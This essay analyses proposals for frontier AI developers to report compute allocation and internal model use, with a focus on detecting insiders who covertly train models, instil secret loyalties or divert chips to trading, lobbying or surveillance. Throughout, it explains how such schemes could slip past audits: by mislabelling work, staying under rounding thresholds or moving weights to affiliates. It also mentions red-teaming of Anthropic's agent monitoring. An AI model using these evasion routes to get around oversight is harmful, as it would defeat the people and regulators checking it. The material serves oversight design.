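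Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases. They don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as a developer can't improve its models a lot with compute it has labelled as something else. That standard is sensible for a slowdown, since a project that mixes safety and capabilities research speeds up AI whatever its owner intended. But some safety research is most useful when researchers do it on the strongest models with the newest methods, and under a cap that work would compete for chips with ordinary capabilities research.

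Dean and Larsen define internal inference to include coding agents, evaluations and the practice runs that models learn from during training, and they divide it into a capabilities part and a safety part. Their sample finished report has no separate line for it. If a company lawyer used an unreleased model to draft a memo, that use would be in the log, but it is hard to say where it would be counted in the published percentages.

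The remaining category is idle compute, which consists of spare machines kept ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. Idle chips run no jobs and leave no log entries, so the developer has to estimate this category. One way is to subtract all logged compute from what the fleet could have delivered. The remainder would also include any work that somebody had left out of the log, so an independent count of the chips is essential.

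Idle chips also affect any rule written as a share of total compute. If a cap allows 15% of compute for capabilities research and counts idle chips in the total, a developer that installs 100,000 new chips and leaves them idle can move another 15,000 working chips into research.

### A fleet of a million chips

Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s, which can deliver 168 million GPU-hours in a 168-hour week. Dean and Larsen illustrate their report with an invented split, shown below with a second invented split for a developer that has slowed down. Both are in millions of GPU-hours per week.

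| Use | Share, normal | GPU-hours | Share, slowed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 107.5 | 19% | 31.9 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 31.9 | 51% | 85.7 |
| Customer output later used in training | 2% | 3.4 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 6.7 | 11% | 18.5 |
| Other research | 4% | 6.7 | 11% | 18.5 |
| Idle | 7% | 11.8 | 7% | 11.8 |

Safeguard classifiers are models that check customers' requests for misuse. "Customer output later used in training" covers cases where a developer answers a customer and then trains a model on the exchange, perhaps after paraphrasing it. The first split adds up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. Dean and Larsen count the 2% as capabilities work, which brings that total to 66%. The published shares in the second split add up to 99%. The missing 1% is presumably the same kind of customer output, because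 adding it would bring capabilities work to the 20% that Dean and Larsen give as its total.

The invented split isn't far from what is known about Anthropic's spending. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reported computing costs in its S-1, the document a company gives US regulators and investors before it sells shares on the stock market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. It spent $2.38 billion of that, at most 27%, on serving paying customers. Free access to its models cost an estimated $640 million at most, or another 7%, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use.

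The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because Dean and Larsen would count free users as customers, and they measure compute in GPU-hours while the filing reports dollars. Still, it is evidently realistic for a developer to spend about two-thirds of its compute on research and internal use. The shares can also change quickly. According to the filing, paying customers had accounted for up to 44% of Anthropic's compute spending a year earlier.

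Larsen and Dean suggest limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute. For the example fleet, that would be 25.2 million GPU-hours a week, less than a quarter of what the developer in the first column uses. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period when AI that does AI research improves itself very quickly. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. The estimate depends on a model of events that have never happened, and Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

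### What the public would see

Each developer would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, on the percentage of its compute that goes to each use. A third-party auditor would verify the report. It would explain how the developer produced and audited the percentages, list the conversion rates for different chips, estimate the error rate, and describe possible mistakes, including any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen argue in a supplement that a developer determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, and that extra measures could bring the error down to about 6%.

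With 26 reports a year, a developer would be less able to choose a flattering period than Anthropic was when it published figures for one week in July. The reports would also be much more frequent than the quarterly risk summaries that California requires.

The most unusual part of the report is a set of short descriptions of about 30 projects that the developer has labelled as something other than capabilities research. The projects would be chosen at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Readers could then judge whether the labels were accurate.

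In the example fleet, 4% of compute over two weeks comes to 13.4 million GPU-hours. A project that used 1,000 H100-equivalents throughout would account for 2.5% of this pool. If a project's share of the pool is *s*, the chance that at least one of 30 draws picks it is 1 − (1 − *s*)^30. This project would therefore have a 53% chance of appearing in the report, while one using 100 H100-equivalents would have a 7% chance.

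A small project is less likely to appear in any single report, but its chance of appearing at least once grows with each report. If the 100-chip project ran all year and the auditor made a fresh draw for each of the 26 reports, that chance would be 86%. Someone who wanted to hide the project could keep it short or label it as capabilities research, since the draw covers only compute outside that category. Dean and Larsen have no reason to sample capabilities research, because a developer that wants to look slow gains nothing by overstating it. However, a developer hiding something else might gain a good deal by labeling other work as capabilities research.

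### Why they want lying to be expensive

Companies publish many figures that they can't be held accountable for. Dean and Larsen want compute reports to go through a channel where false reports are penalized. They would start with the safety framework that large developers already have to publish under California's SB 53, then move as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures or a regulation with tough penalties.

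California's law is a weak starting point. With penalties of at most $1 million per violation, a developer that lied in all 26 reports in a year would face at most $26 million, even if each false report counted as a separate violation. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

Executives have more to fear from financial disclosures, because investors can sue over material misstatements and deliberate ones can be crimes. Compute already appears in Anthropic's S-1, but in a form that is of limited use here. As Tom's Hardware explains, the filing follows accounting categories, and its research line combines training, research and all internal use. Anthropic also treats its compute as one pool for every kind of work, and the filing doesn't explain how the company divides it. If its policy staff used an unreleased model, the cost would probably be in the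 same line as its largest training run.

Dean and Larsen name three risks that would remain despite liability: executives who lie anyway, conspiracies inside the company that its leaders don't know about, and Goodharting, which means meeting a target on paper while defeating its purpose. A developer could Goodhart without lying outright, for instance by having another company do its capabilities research or by stretching the definition of safety work. They recommend that each report explicitly state that the developer isn't doing these things, so that a developer that does them has made a false statement.

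They also expect the rule to change behaviour inside the company, because a chief executive and board who are liable for the numbers will want to be sure they are right and will probably assign people to check them. This would give leaders who don't know about a covert exploitation scheme a strong new reason to look for it. The extra penalty for misreporting may do little to deter leaders who run such a scheme, since they have already accepted the risk of much worse charges.

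### Minimum shares and published safety research

Three months earlier, in August 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, had published *How to pace the US frontier*, which tried to avoid sorting research into types at all. It appeared shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The group developed its ideas in about a week and called them tentative.

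Under one of its main options, a developer might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on external customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, or donate that 25% to outside safety organisations. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. On the example fleet, customers would get 117.6 million GPU-hours a week, safety research 42 million and capabilities research 8.4 million. With 7% of the chips idle, though, the two minimums would exceed the compute in use, so a regulator would have to apply them only to the chips that were running.

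The AI Futures Project thought a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more than the regulator and most research is a bit of both. Publication avoids this problem, because a company that did capabilities research on the compute reserved for published work would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the code and results.

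Too much openness might lead safety researchers to avoid the company's real code and algorithms for fear of leaking them, which would make their work less relevant. The group therefore suggested exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors for more exceptions, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still disclosed. The minimum could start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if a developer spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% once the arrangement worked.

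The customer share also needs safeguards against misreporting, because a developer could pay another company to generate training data with the developer's own models, and the compute would look like ordinary sales. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. In November, Dean and Larsen were less strict, counting compute that feeds into training as capabilities work instead of banning the practice.

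By November the group had also gone back to distinguishing capabilities research from other work, which it had hoped to avoid, because a cap on capabilities research works only if someone decides what counts. The rule that mixed work counts as capabilities makes many of those decisions easier, and the 30 project descriptions give the public a small sample of what full publication would have shown. But the auditor still has to judge research that the company understands better. The August plan claimed that compute shares would make bribery easier to catch because the rule was black and white, and the need for judgement weakens that advantage. A government that wanted to favour one developer might also find it useful to have a say over which projects count.

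The August plan would leave less compute in which an insider could hide a private project. About 95% of compute would either serve outside customers or produce published work, so the insider would have to use the remaining 5% or pose as a customer. Under this plan, outsiders would learn little about how that 5% was used, whereas the November log would cover every job in it.

Another of the August options addresses exclusive access to the strongest models by letting developers use a model for AI research only some time, perhaps nine months, after it finished training. Customers would then often get a model before the developer's own researchers, who now get it first. An auditor would need the model field in Dean and Larsen's log to check compliance. The rule would not stop an executive from using a newer model to trade or to plan a political campaign, because neither is AI research.

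The simplest rule on the list is a pause, which a government could enforce by requiring developers to use their compute only for outside customers and leave the rest of their chips idle. The AI Futures Project noted that even then, developers might generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

### An earlier proposal: daily totals

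An earlier and much shorter proposal addressed the fear of covert power more directly. Its premise is that the first developer to build AI as capable as people will try to make its lead permanent by secretly using as much compute as it can, as early as it can. To expose this, each developer would publish audited totals of its compute spending roughly every day, with sensible breakdowns of training and inference. The public could watch these totals, as could competitors, who would watch closely because they have the most to lose and could raise the alarm if a total jumped.

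The proposal is attractive because compute spending is easier to measure than risk. Companies already publish audited accounts of their cash, and an auditor can check a total without understanding the research behind it. To prevent false reports, the proposal relies on severe financial and criminal penalties for executives, as Dean and Larsen later did.

The case for public accounts is too optimistic about hidden compute. It assumes that the totals would easily capture a developer that rented tens of thousands of chips through intermediaries, but Lifland treats finding such chips as a separate task for auditors. A daily total would also miss any scheme that didn't need more chips. If a developer with a million H100-equivalents secretly moved 10,000 of them from ordinary experiments to a project for its chief executive, its reported total would stay the same, and its figures for training and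 inference might too. Someone would have to inspect individual jobs to notice the change.

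## The case for detailed confidential reports with public summaries

An auditor who could inspect individual computing jobs would see a developer's research plans, its customers' activity and its staff's habits, and no company would agree to publish all that. Under another group of proposals, regulators and auditors would therefore receive detailed reports in confidence, and the public would get summaries. These proposals deal less with how a developer divides its chips and more with its internal models, including what the models can do, who uses them and for what.

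### What developers would report about their models

California, New York and the EU all ask developers for some information about internal use of their models, but none of them spells out what to include. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues at MATS Research, an AI safety training program, list questions for developers to answer.

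The questions fall into four categories. Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and how far their abilities differ in areas such as hacking. It would also report their scores on tests of AI research. Under usage, it would report the kinds of tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Safety mitigations cover monitoring, attempts to defeat that monitoring, and tests for misaligned behaviour. Governance covers prohibited uses, rules for staff, and who has access.

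To answer one of the capability questions, a developer would report the share of its internal inference compute used by internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. A rising share would suggest that the company was relying more on models that few outsiders can examine.

The figure is ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. But when they explain the figure, they contrast internal models with public ones. Suppose a developer uses 100 GPU-hours for internal inference: 50 for research on an unreleased model, 40 for research on a released model, and 10 for office work on a released model. Internally deployed models account for 90% of those hours under the definition and 50% under the explanation.

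The developer could also choose whether to measure in GPU-hours or tokens. If an unreleased model produces 20% of the tokens but needs five times as much chip time per token as the other models, it accounts for 56% of the GPU-hours. A regulator would have to set both the definition and the unit before comparing two companies.

The question about tasks could reveal more. A full answer would have to mention any lawyers or lobbyists who used an unreleased model, although the suggested answers are all technical, such as coding, evaluations and generating training data. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to report new privileged tasks promptly. Trading and lobbying don't count as privileged, so a developer could start using a model for either without having to report it promptly.

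A developer would report roughly how many employees can use its internal models, their seniority, and any tiers of access. Charnock and colleagues do have covert exploitation in mind here, arguing that this information would help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and how few people control the strongest systems. They cite Forethought's work on coups. If a company disclosed that 4,000 people could use a model but only six could use it without monitoring, an investigator would know whose activity to examine.

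Their examples of prohibited uses are mostly things a model must not do unsupervised, such as changing its own weights or reading customer data. Rules for people come under a separate question about staff policies, which would cover a ban on trading on a model's forecasts if the company had one.

Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer everything, so they pick four disclosures to start with: the worrying model behaviours that a developer monitors, the gap between the abilities of its internal and public models, the safety measures in place, and the human review of the training pipeline. They chose these because the benefits are large and the burden on companies is small. Their list leaves out inference shares, tasks, access and prohibited uses.

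Two of the four would still help a little. The gap in abilities shows roughly how much of a head start an insider has. Human review of the training pipeline makes it harder to build a secret loyalty into the next model, although colleagues could approve each other's changes.

### Who would get which version

Charnock and colleagues describe the risks of disclosing each kind of information and suggest ways to reduce them. Most of their suggestions involve giving the public less detail, publishing later, or both.

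| Information | For the public | For auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| How internal models relate to released ones | The facts, after a short delay | The facts, straight away |
| Share of internal inference | A normalised figure or general summary | GPU-hours, under a confidentiality agreement or in a private filing |
| Tasks and autonomy | Broad uses, such as help with coding | The particular pipelines that use models, and how freely the models act |
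| Safety measures | A general or redacted description | Details that an attacker could exploit |
| Access and governance | A general summary | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues considered putting the information in system cards, but those appear only when a company releases a model. A separate report would also cover work that never leads to a release.

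Besides protecting trade secrets, confidentiality could encourage companies to look for problems. A company that has to publish whatever it finds may avoid looking too hard. Charnock and colleagues attribute this worry to METR, the evaluator that questioned one of Anthropic's risk reports, and think private reviews could make companies more open.

They also give examples of companies letting outsiders in. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Those companies agreed to the tests, and it would be much harder to force a reluctant chief executive to open the records.

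For now, Charnock and colleagues would let each developer decide what to publish and what to report privately. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That argument may be true of a company describing its safety measures, but it is less convincing for an executive with a secret project.

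Private reports would also be little help if the person misusing the model worked for the government that received them, unless legislators from all major parties saw them too, as Forethought suggested.

### Treating insiders as a threat

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives more attention to people who misuse models. The report, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and published in April, explains how to write one risk report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It deals separately with AI that misbehaves on its own and with employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with internal models.

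For each threat, a developer would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity. An insider's means depend on how much more the internal model can do than a public one, and on whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. Evidence about motive would include background checks, security violations and the number of people flagged as possible risks.

The evidence on opportunity is the most useful for detecting covert exploitation. Delaney and colleagues want a developer to state roughly how many people have each kind of access:

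- using a model to generate output;
- fine-tuning it;
- getting hold of its weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable;
- using versions with weaker safety filters, such as the "helpful only" models that Anthropic has described.

Someone who wants to give a model a secret loyalty would normally need to retrain it, so the number of people who can fine-tune it matters more than the total number of users. If the number of people with access to helpful-only models rose from 12 to 40 in a quarter, but the company had started no new safety tests, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

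A developer would also report whether it logs every interaction with its internal models, checks the logs for unusual patterns, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. If it omitted any of the suggested evidence, it would have to explain why, so that readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a confidential annex, since details of access controls and monitoring could show a malicious employee how to get around them. The rest would be more suitable for a public summary, so the public would learn least about the part most relevant to covert exploitation.

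The annex covers only three kinds of harm: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse such as bioweapons or large cyberattacks, and theft of model weights. Sabotage includes manipulating the training of later models, so giving them a secret loyalty would count. Private trading and covert lobbying wouldn't count unless they involved one of the three harms.

Delaney and colleagues also consider an insider who betrays the company, perhaps because of a grievance, an ideology or a foreign government. Because the company writes the annex, it would be better at exposing a small group of staff than at exposing the company's leaders, particularly if a regulator compared the counts from one quarter to the next.

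Companies may be willing to admit weaknesses on this subject. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made.

They would require a new report within 14 days if a change invalidated the developer's earlier argument that internal use was safe, with quarterly reports as a backstop. But the duty would apply only to systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, so it might not cover an executive who ran a private campaign on a released model with far more chips than a customer could afford.

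### Usage policies and research metrics

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers write internal usage policies setting out who may use an internal model and for what purposes. It also proposed that they share selected information about internal use with particular outsiders. Apollo was also concerned that a few people inside a company could gain power without anyone noticing.

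A usage policy would make a log much easier to interpret. In Dean and Larsen's design, an auditor could see that an account belonging to the policy team had put millions of tokens through an unreleased model, but couldn't tell whether that was allowed. The auditor could check the log against a written policy. But the company would write its own rules, and vague rules would allow almost anything.

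Alan Chan and colleagues propose another set of metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, though they concede that no single one is enough. Delaney and colleagues recommend several of them, including how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a given level of performance, and how AI systems compare with people on the same research tasks. These track the speed of AI research, and a covert project would hardly affect them.

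Two others could be more revealing. One is how much AI takes part in important decisions, such as approving training runs or allocating compute. If an AI system allocates the chips, whoever can instruct it may be able to divert some without asking a colleague. The other is the distribution of compute budgets among researchers, which Chan and colleagues suggest as a rough sign of each researcher's productivity. A regulator could also use it to spot someone with an unusually large budget and no obvious reason for it, although a public summary would probably have to leave out anything that identified individuals.

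### What the two policy plans would require

The longer version of Fist and colleagues' recommendations, which the Institute for Progress published in August 2026, relies more on public disclosure than the proposals above. It asks frontier developers to publish how much compute they use for each stage of training, for other research and for commercial inference. It also asks them to publish how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, how often people review AI's work, and which research tasks they have handed to AI.

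Congress would not force companies to publish any of this. Employees would encourage their leaders to share it and press for common standards through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. The Institute for Progress accepts that only the government should see some particularly sensitive information, but it generally prefers public disclosure. It argues that the public interest in what companies are doing outweighs most commercial concerns.

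It does call for legal duties on four subjects: how developers manage the risks of automated research, incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and model specs. Forethought wants model specs to prohibit helping with coups, and compulsory publication would let anyone check whether a developer's spec did so. A published spec would not reveal a secret loyalty, but a tester could at least compare the spec with how the model behaved.

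The Institute for Progress shares Forethought's worry that a company could gain power from models far ahead of everyone else's, though it calls the risk speculative. But the institute's compute categories cover research and commercial inference, so they leave out a model that helps the company's lobbyists or traders.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint from the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would legally require developers to report confidentially to a federal regulator. They would report every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and within four business days on any significant change in between. The blueprint borrows this timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

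The main figure would be the share of compute used for autonomous work, broken down into categories set by Congress. A developer would also report how much of the AI's output people check and whether they have enough time and information to check it properly. It could add its own estimates, such as how many human researchers the AI replaces, but only to supplement figures that an auditor can verify.

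The public would get a summary only for the category of safety, evaluation and oversight, along with an annual government report that combined the companies' figures. It would therefore learn less about any one company's compute than under Dean and Larsen's plan. The regulator could learn much more, because developers would have to keep internal records, which could be examined if a filing looked suspicious. Developers would face penalties for lying or failing to keep the records, but would be protected if they corrected an honest mistake.

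Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants a standing team of government examiners at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Whistleblowers and incident reports could prompt extra examinations. These might catch covert exploitation that would not appear in routine filings, if the examiners had authority to investigate complaints about trading or politics.

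The blueprint may not give them that authority. Developers would have to address five risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI that escapes control. Insider misuse is not a separate category. An executive's use of an internal model to run a large influence campaign might count as harmful manipulation, because the safety rules apply regardless of who uses the model. But the detailed filings cover only research, so they wouldn't include the compute used for the campaign.

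In October, the group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Like the August blueprint, it was about AI's part in building AI. At the time, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers.

### Who could demand the reports

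No federal agency has a general power to demand these reports. Prosecutors could use existing laws on fraud, securities and hacking if an AI system took part in an alleged crime, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* But they would need to suspect a crime first, and regular reports are meant to give somebody grounds for suspicion.

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Officials with that much influence could probably obtain much information informally. They could also question some companies and not others, and outsiders might not know what they had received.

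The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers a more orderly route. By May 2026, it had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Institute for Progress wants it to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside frontier developers, where they could learn about major research projects and internal deployments. The government would then have regular access without waiting for a written report, but companies can currently refuse to let the staff in.

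A compulsory report for every developer would need an act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, comes closest. As the Institute for Progress describes it, the bill would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This would be a national version of what California already collects, and it would not include usage logs or compute shares.

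The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would extend incident reporting to models used only inside the company. One of its tests is whether a model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can greatly accelerate AI research. A model that did so on an executive's instructions wouldn't meet that test.

Another bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, might do more against covert exploitation. It would strengthen protections for people who report security weaknesses, dangers to the public or violations of the law. Illegal trading with a company model could fall in the last category, even if the model worked as intended.

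In September, senators moved to have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission already pursues companies that deceive consumers, so it would be a natural choice to punish false reports, but it has less experience judging how AI research teams use their chips.

The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would require developers to test their strongest models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Vanguard reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.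 Congress was away until after the midterm elections.

States could require more in the meantime, but the federal bills differ in how much state law they would leave in place. Anthropic's draft would override parts of it. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, complying with federal rules would satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well, so a state law requiring companies to report who had used their unreleased models could remain in force.

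### Duties on the company instead of the model

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued in May that the government should decide which developers to review, whereas most AI rules begin by deciding which models they cover. A frontier system's abilities come from the underlying model, the software built around it and the compute that runs it, so a review of the model alone can miss the other two.

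The same reasoning applies to covert exploitation. An insider could connect a model that a regulator had already reviewed to trading software and give it a thousand times the usual inference compute. The insider could also train a smaller model on a larger one's output and stay below a threshold set in training operations. If the duty applies to the company, it would have to record either project, whatever model the project used.

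Rules that apply to companies must also define which companies they cover. The August blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that spent billions on a model it had no plans to sell would be exempt from California's quarterly summaries, which depend on revenue, but would still have to make the blueprint's filings.

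The blueprint would require company-wide filings only for automated research. To cover trading, lobbying and government work, Congress would have to require developers to report all internal use, with access counts like those that Delaney and colleagues suggest. The law would also need to cover affiliates and anyone else to whom the developer gave the weights. A chief executive could otherwise avoid reporting by passing a copy of the model to a separate firm, or by letting a partner run it in the partner's own data centre.

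## What honest records would show about research, trading, lobbying and government work

If a law did cover all internal use, and a developer truthfully logged every job, including jobs on models it had given to partners, the records would include any covert scheme. An auditor's chance of finding the scheme would depend on how much compute it used, which category it fell into, and what other documents the auditor could compare with the log.

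### How much compute each scheme would need

On the example fleet of a million H100-equivalents, one percentage point of compute is 10,000 chips running continuously, or 1.68 million GPU-hours a week. Real fleets are similar in size. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents from the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed.

How much work 10,000 chips can do depends on the model, and the leading American developers rarely publish figures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published some in early 2025, in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. Over 24 hours, an average of about 1,800 chips similar to the H100 processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or roughly 1,070 output tokens per second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each chip served about 51 streams of text at once. If an AI agent is one such stream,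 10,000 chips would support about 510,000 agents.

That is probably too many for a frontier model in 2026, which may be much larger and whose agents often read long files before writing anything. If each agent needed ten times the chip time, 10,000 chips would support about 51,000 agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August, which would need about 6,000 chips at that rate.

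The table below uses the slower rate for everything except training. The amounts of work are invented. The first row assumes that an H100 performs at most 10^15 operations a second and that a real training run achieves 40% of that.

| Covert use | Assumed work | GPU-hours a week | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^26 operations over three months | 5.3 million | 3.2% |
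| Retraining a model to give it a secret loyalty | 1,000 chips for one week | 168,000 | 0.1% |
| Government surveillance | Reading 2,000 tokens a day from each of 10 million people | 230,000 | 0.14% |
| Trading | Writing 50,000 tokens about each of 5,000 companies, five days a week | 3,200 | 0.002% |
| Lobbying | Writing a million letters of 500 tokens in one week | 1,300 | 0.0008% |

The training run, which is just big enough to meet California's threshold, would occupy about 32,000 chips. The trading and lobbying schemes together would need fewer than 30. Rounding to whole percentages in a report can hide up to half a percentage point, which is 5,000 chips on this fleet.

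An insider might want far more compute than the table allows, because extra inference compute can improve a model's answers. A trader who used a thousand times as much would need nearly 2% of the fleet and would compete with research teams for chips. But a cautious trader would choose to use only a small amount.

### AI research

An honest developer would record an executive's private training run as capabilities research. Secret training on the scale of the first row would therefore raise that category's published share of compute from 64% to about 67% if the chips came from customers' work or idle machines, and readers could ask why. If the chips came from other experiments, the share would stay at 64%.

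The log would be more useful because it would show the job's owner, code, datasets and agents, which an auditor could compare with the company's approved research plan. A large run that belonged to no team and led to no release would stand out. Retraining a model to give it a secret loyalty would be harder to spot, since developers retrain their models constantly. Someone would have to read enough of the dataset to notice that the examples favoured a particular person.

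For now, the log would probably also name the people who helped with a covert project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. So an executive who wanted a private model would still need skilled staff, each of whom could refuse or talk. That protection is weakening, though. Between March and October, the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

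### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from chips

Figures for research compute would also help outsiders judge why a developer is pulling ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) takes METR's estimate of AI's share to be 80%, but argues that the true share is below 50%, because Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips.

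He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. The benefit of an extra chip therefore depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, each chip becomes more valuable, and a company that can buy chips at a constant price will keep adding them until research compute has also grown *K* times.

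Progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which is *K*. The labour term accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. Tadepalli concedes that the remaining 20% is unexplained.

If research compute stays fixed, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, because 3.5^0.55 is roughly 2. METR (2026) guessed almost exactly the same productivity multiple in a July note. If compute grows in step with productivity, researchers need only become twice as productive.

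The weakest assumption is the constant price. Extra research chips have to come from new purchases, training or customers, and each batch may cost more than the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answer that AI would account for 80% of the combined gain only if the price of an extra chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. The formula does give that result. He also considers it implausible that Anthropic was simply slow to move its chips.

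Tadepalli had no published figures for the growth in research compute, so he inferred it from Anthropic's incentives. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training and experiments are different uses. Anthropic's S-1 offers some indirect support because paying customers' share of its compute spending seems to have fallen over the year to mid-2026. That would leave more for everything else, though this includes training and free users as well as research. A year of audited compute allocation reports would show whether research compute had doubled, and therefore whether a limit on it, which Tadepalli thinks his result favours, would slow the company much.

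The same formula suggests that covertly diverting 10,000 of the 640,000 chips used for capabilities research would slow progress by about 0.7%, which nobody could distinguish from normal monthly variation. Speeding up research by 10% through compute alone would take about 150,000 more chips. Allocation reports are therefore much better suited to exposing a company that is speeding up its research than an executive who diverts chips to a private project.

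### Where trading, lobbying and government work would go

Dean and Larsen sort jobs by whether they make models more capable, which is the right question for a slowdown. Forecasting share prices or drafting a letter to a senator doesn't make a model more capable, so a truthful developer would report both outside capabilities research. The closest category in the sample report is "other research", with 4% of the fleet, or 40,000 chips. Surveillance for a government agency would go under "serving customers", which has 190,000 chips.

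Adding lines for finance, lobbying and government customers would not help much, because the trading scheme in the table uses about 19 chips and its line would still round to zero. Reporting how many accounts outside research had used unreleased models, and how many tokens they had processed, would be more informative. An auditor could then compare a finance team's use with its own past use. A billion tokens a week would be large compared with that team's usual amount, even though it is a negligible share of the fleet's total.

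Companies could make the auditor's job easier by limiting which models each department may use. If lobbyists and finance staff could use only models that customers already had, the auditor could treat any entry that paired one of their accounts with an unreleased model as a breach, without having to judge what the person was trying to do.

### Trading

The access list is the best place to start, because only people who could use the model before its release had an advantage to exploit. The usage log would show when each of them used it and, unless zero data retention applied, what they asked. Someone who kept asking for earnings forecasts might be managing the company's cash or testing the model's forecasting ability. To tell whether they were trading on the forecasts instead, an auditor would need to know what they had bought and sold.

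Public filings would seldom help. In the United States, directors, senior officers and large shareholders must report trades in their own company's shares within two business days. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US shares must list their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. An engineer who bought shares in other companies through a private account would file neither report. Regulators can ask brokers for a customer's records, but they need a reason to look at that customer.

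A developer could close much of this gap itself by requiring everyone with early access to report their personal trades, as many financial firms already do. The auditor could then compare the times of those trades with the times of requests to the model. A request for a forecast at ten o'clock and a large purchase at twenty past would be much stronger evidence than a profitable year. A trader whose forecasts were right 55% of the time would need nearly 400 trades before a standard statistical test could rule out luck.

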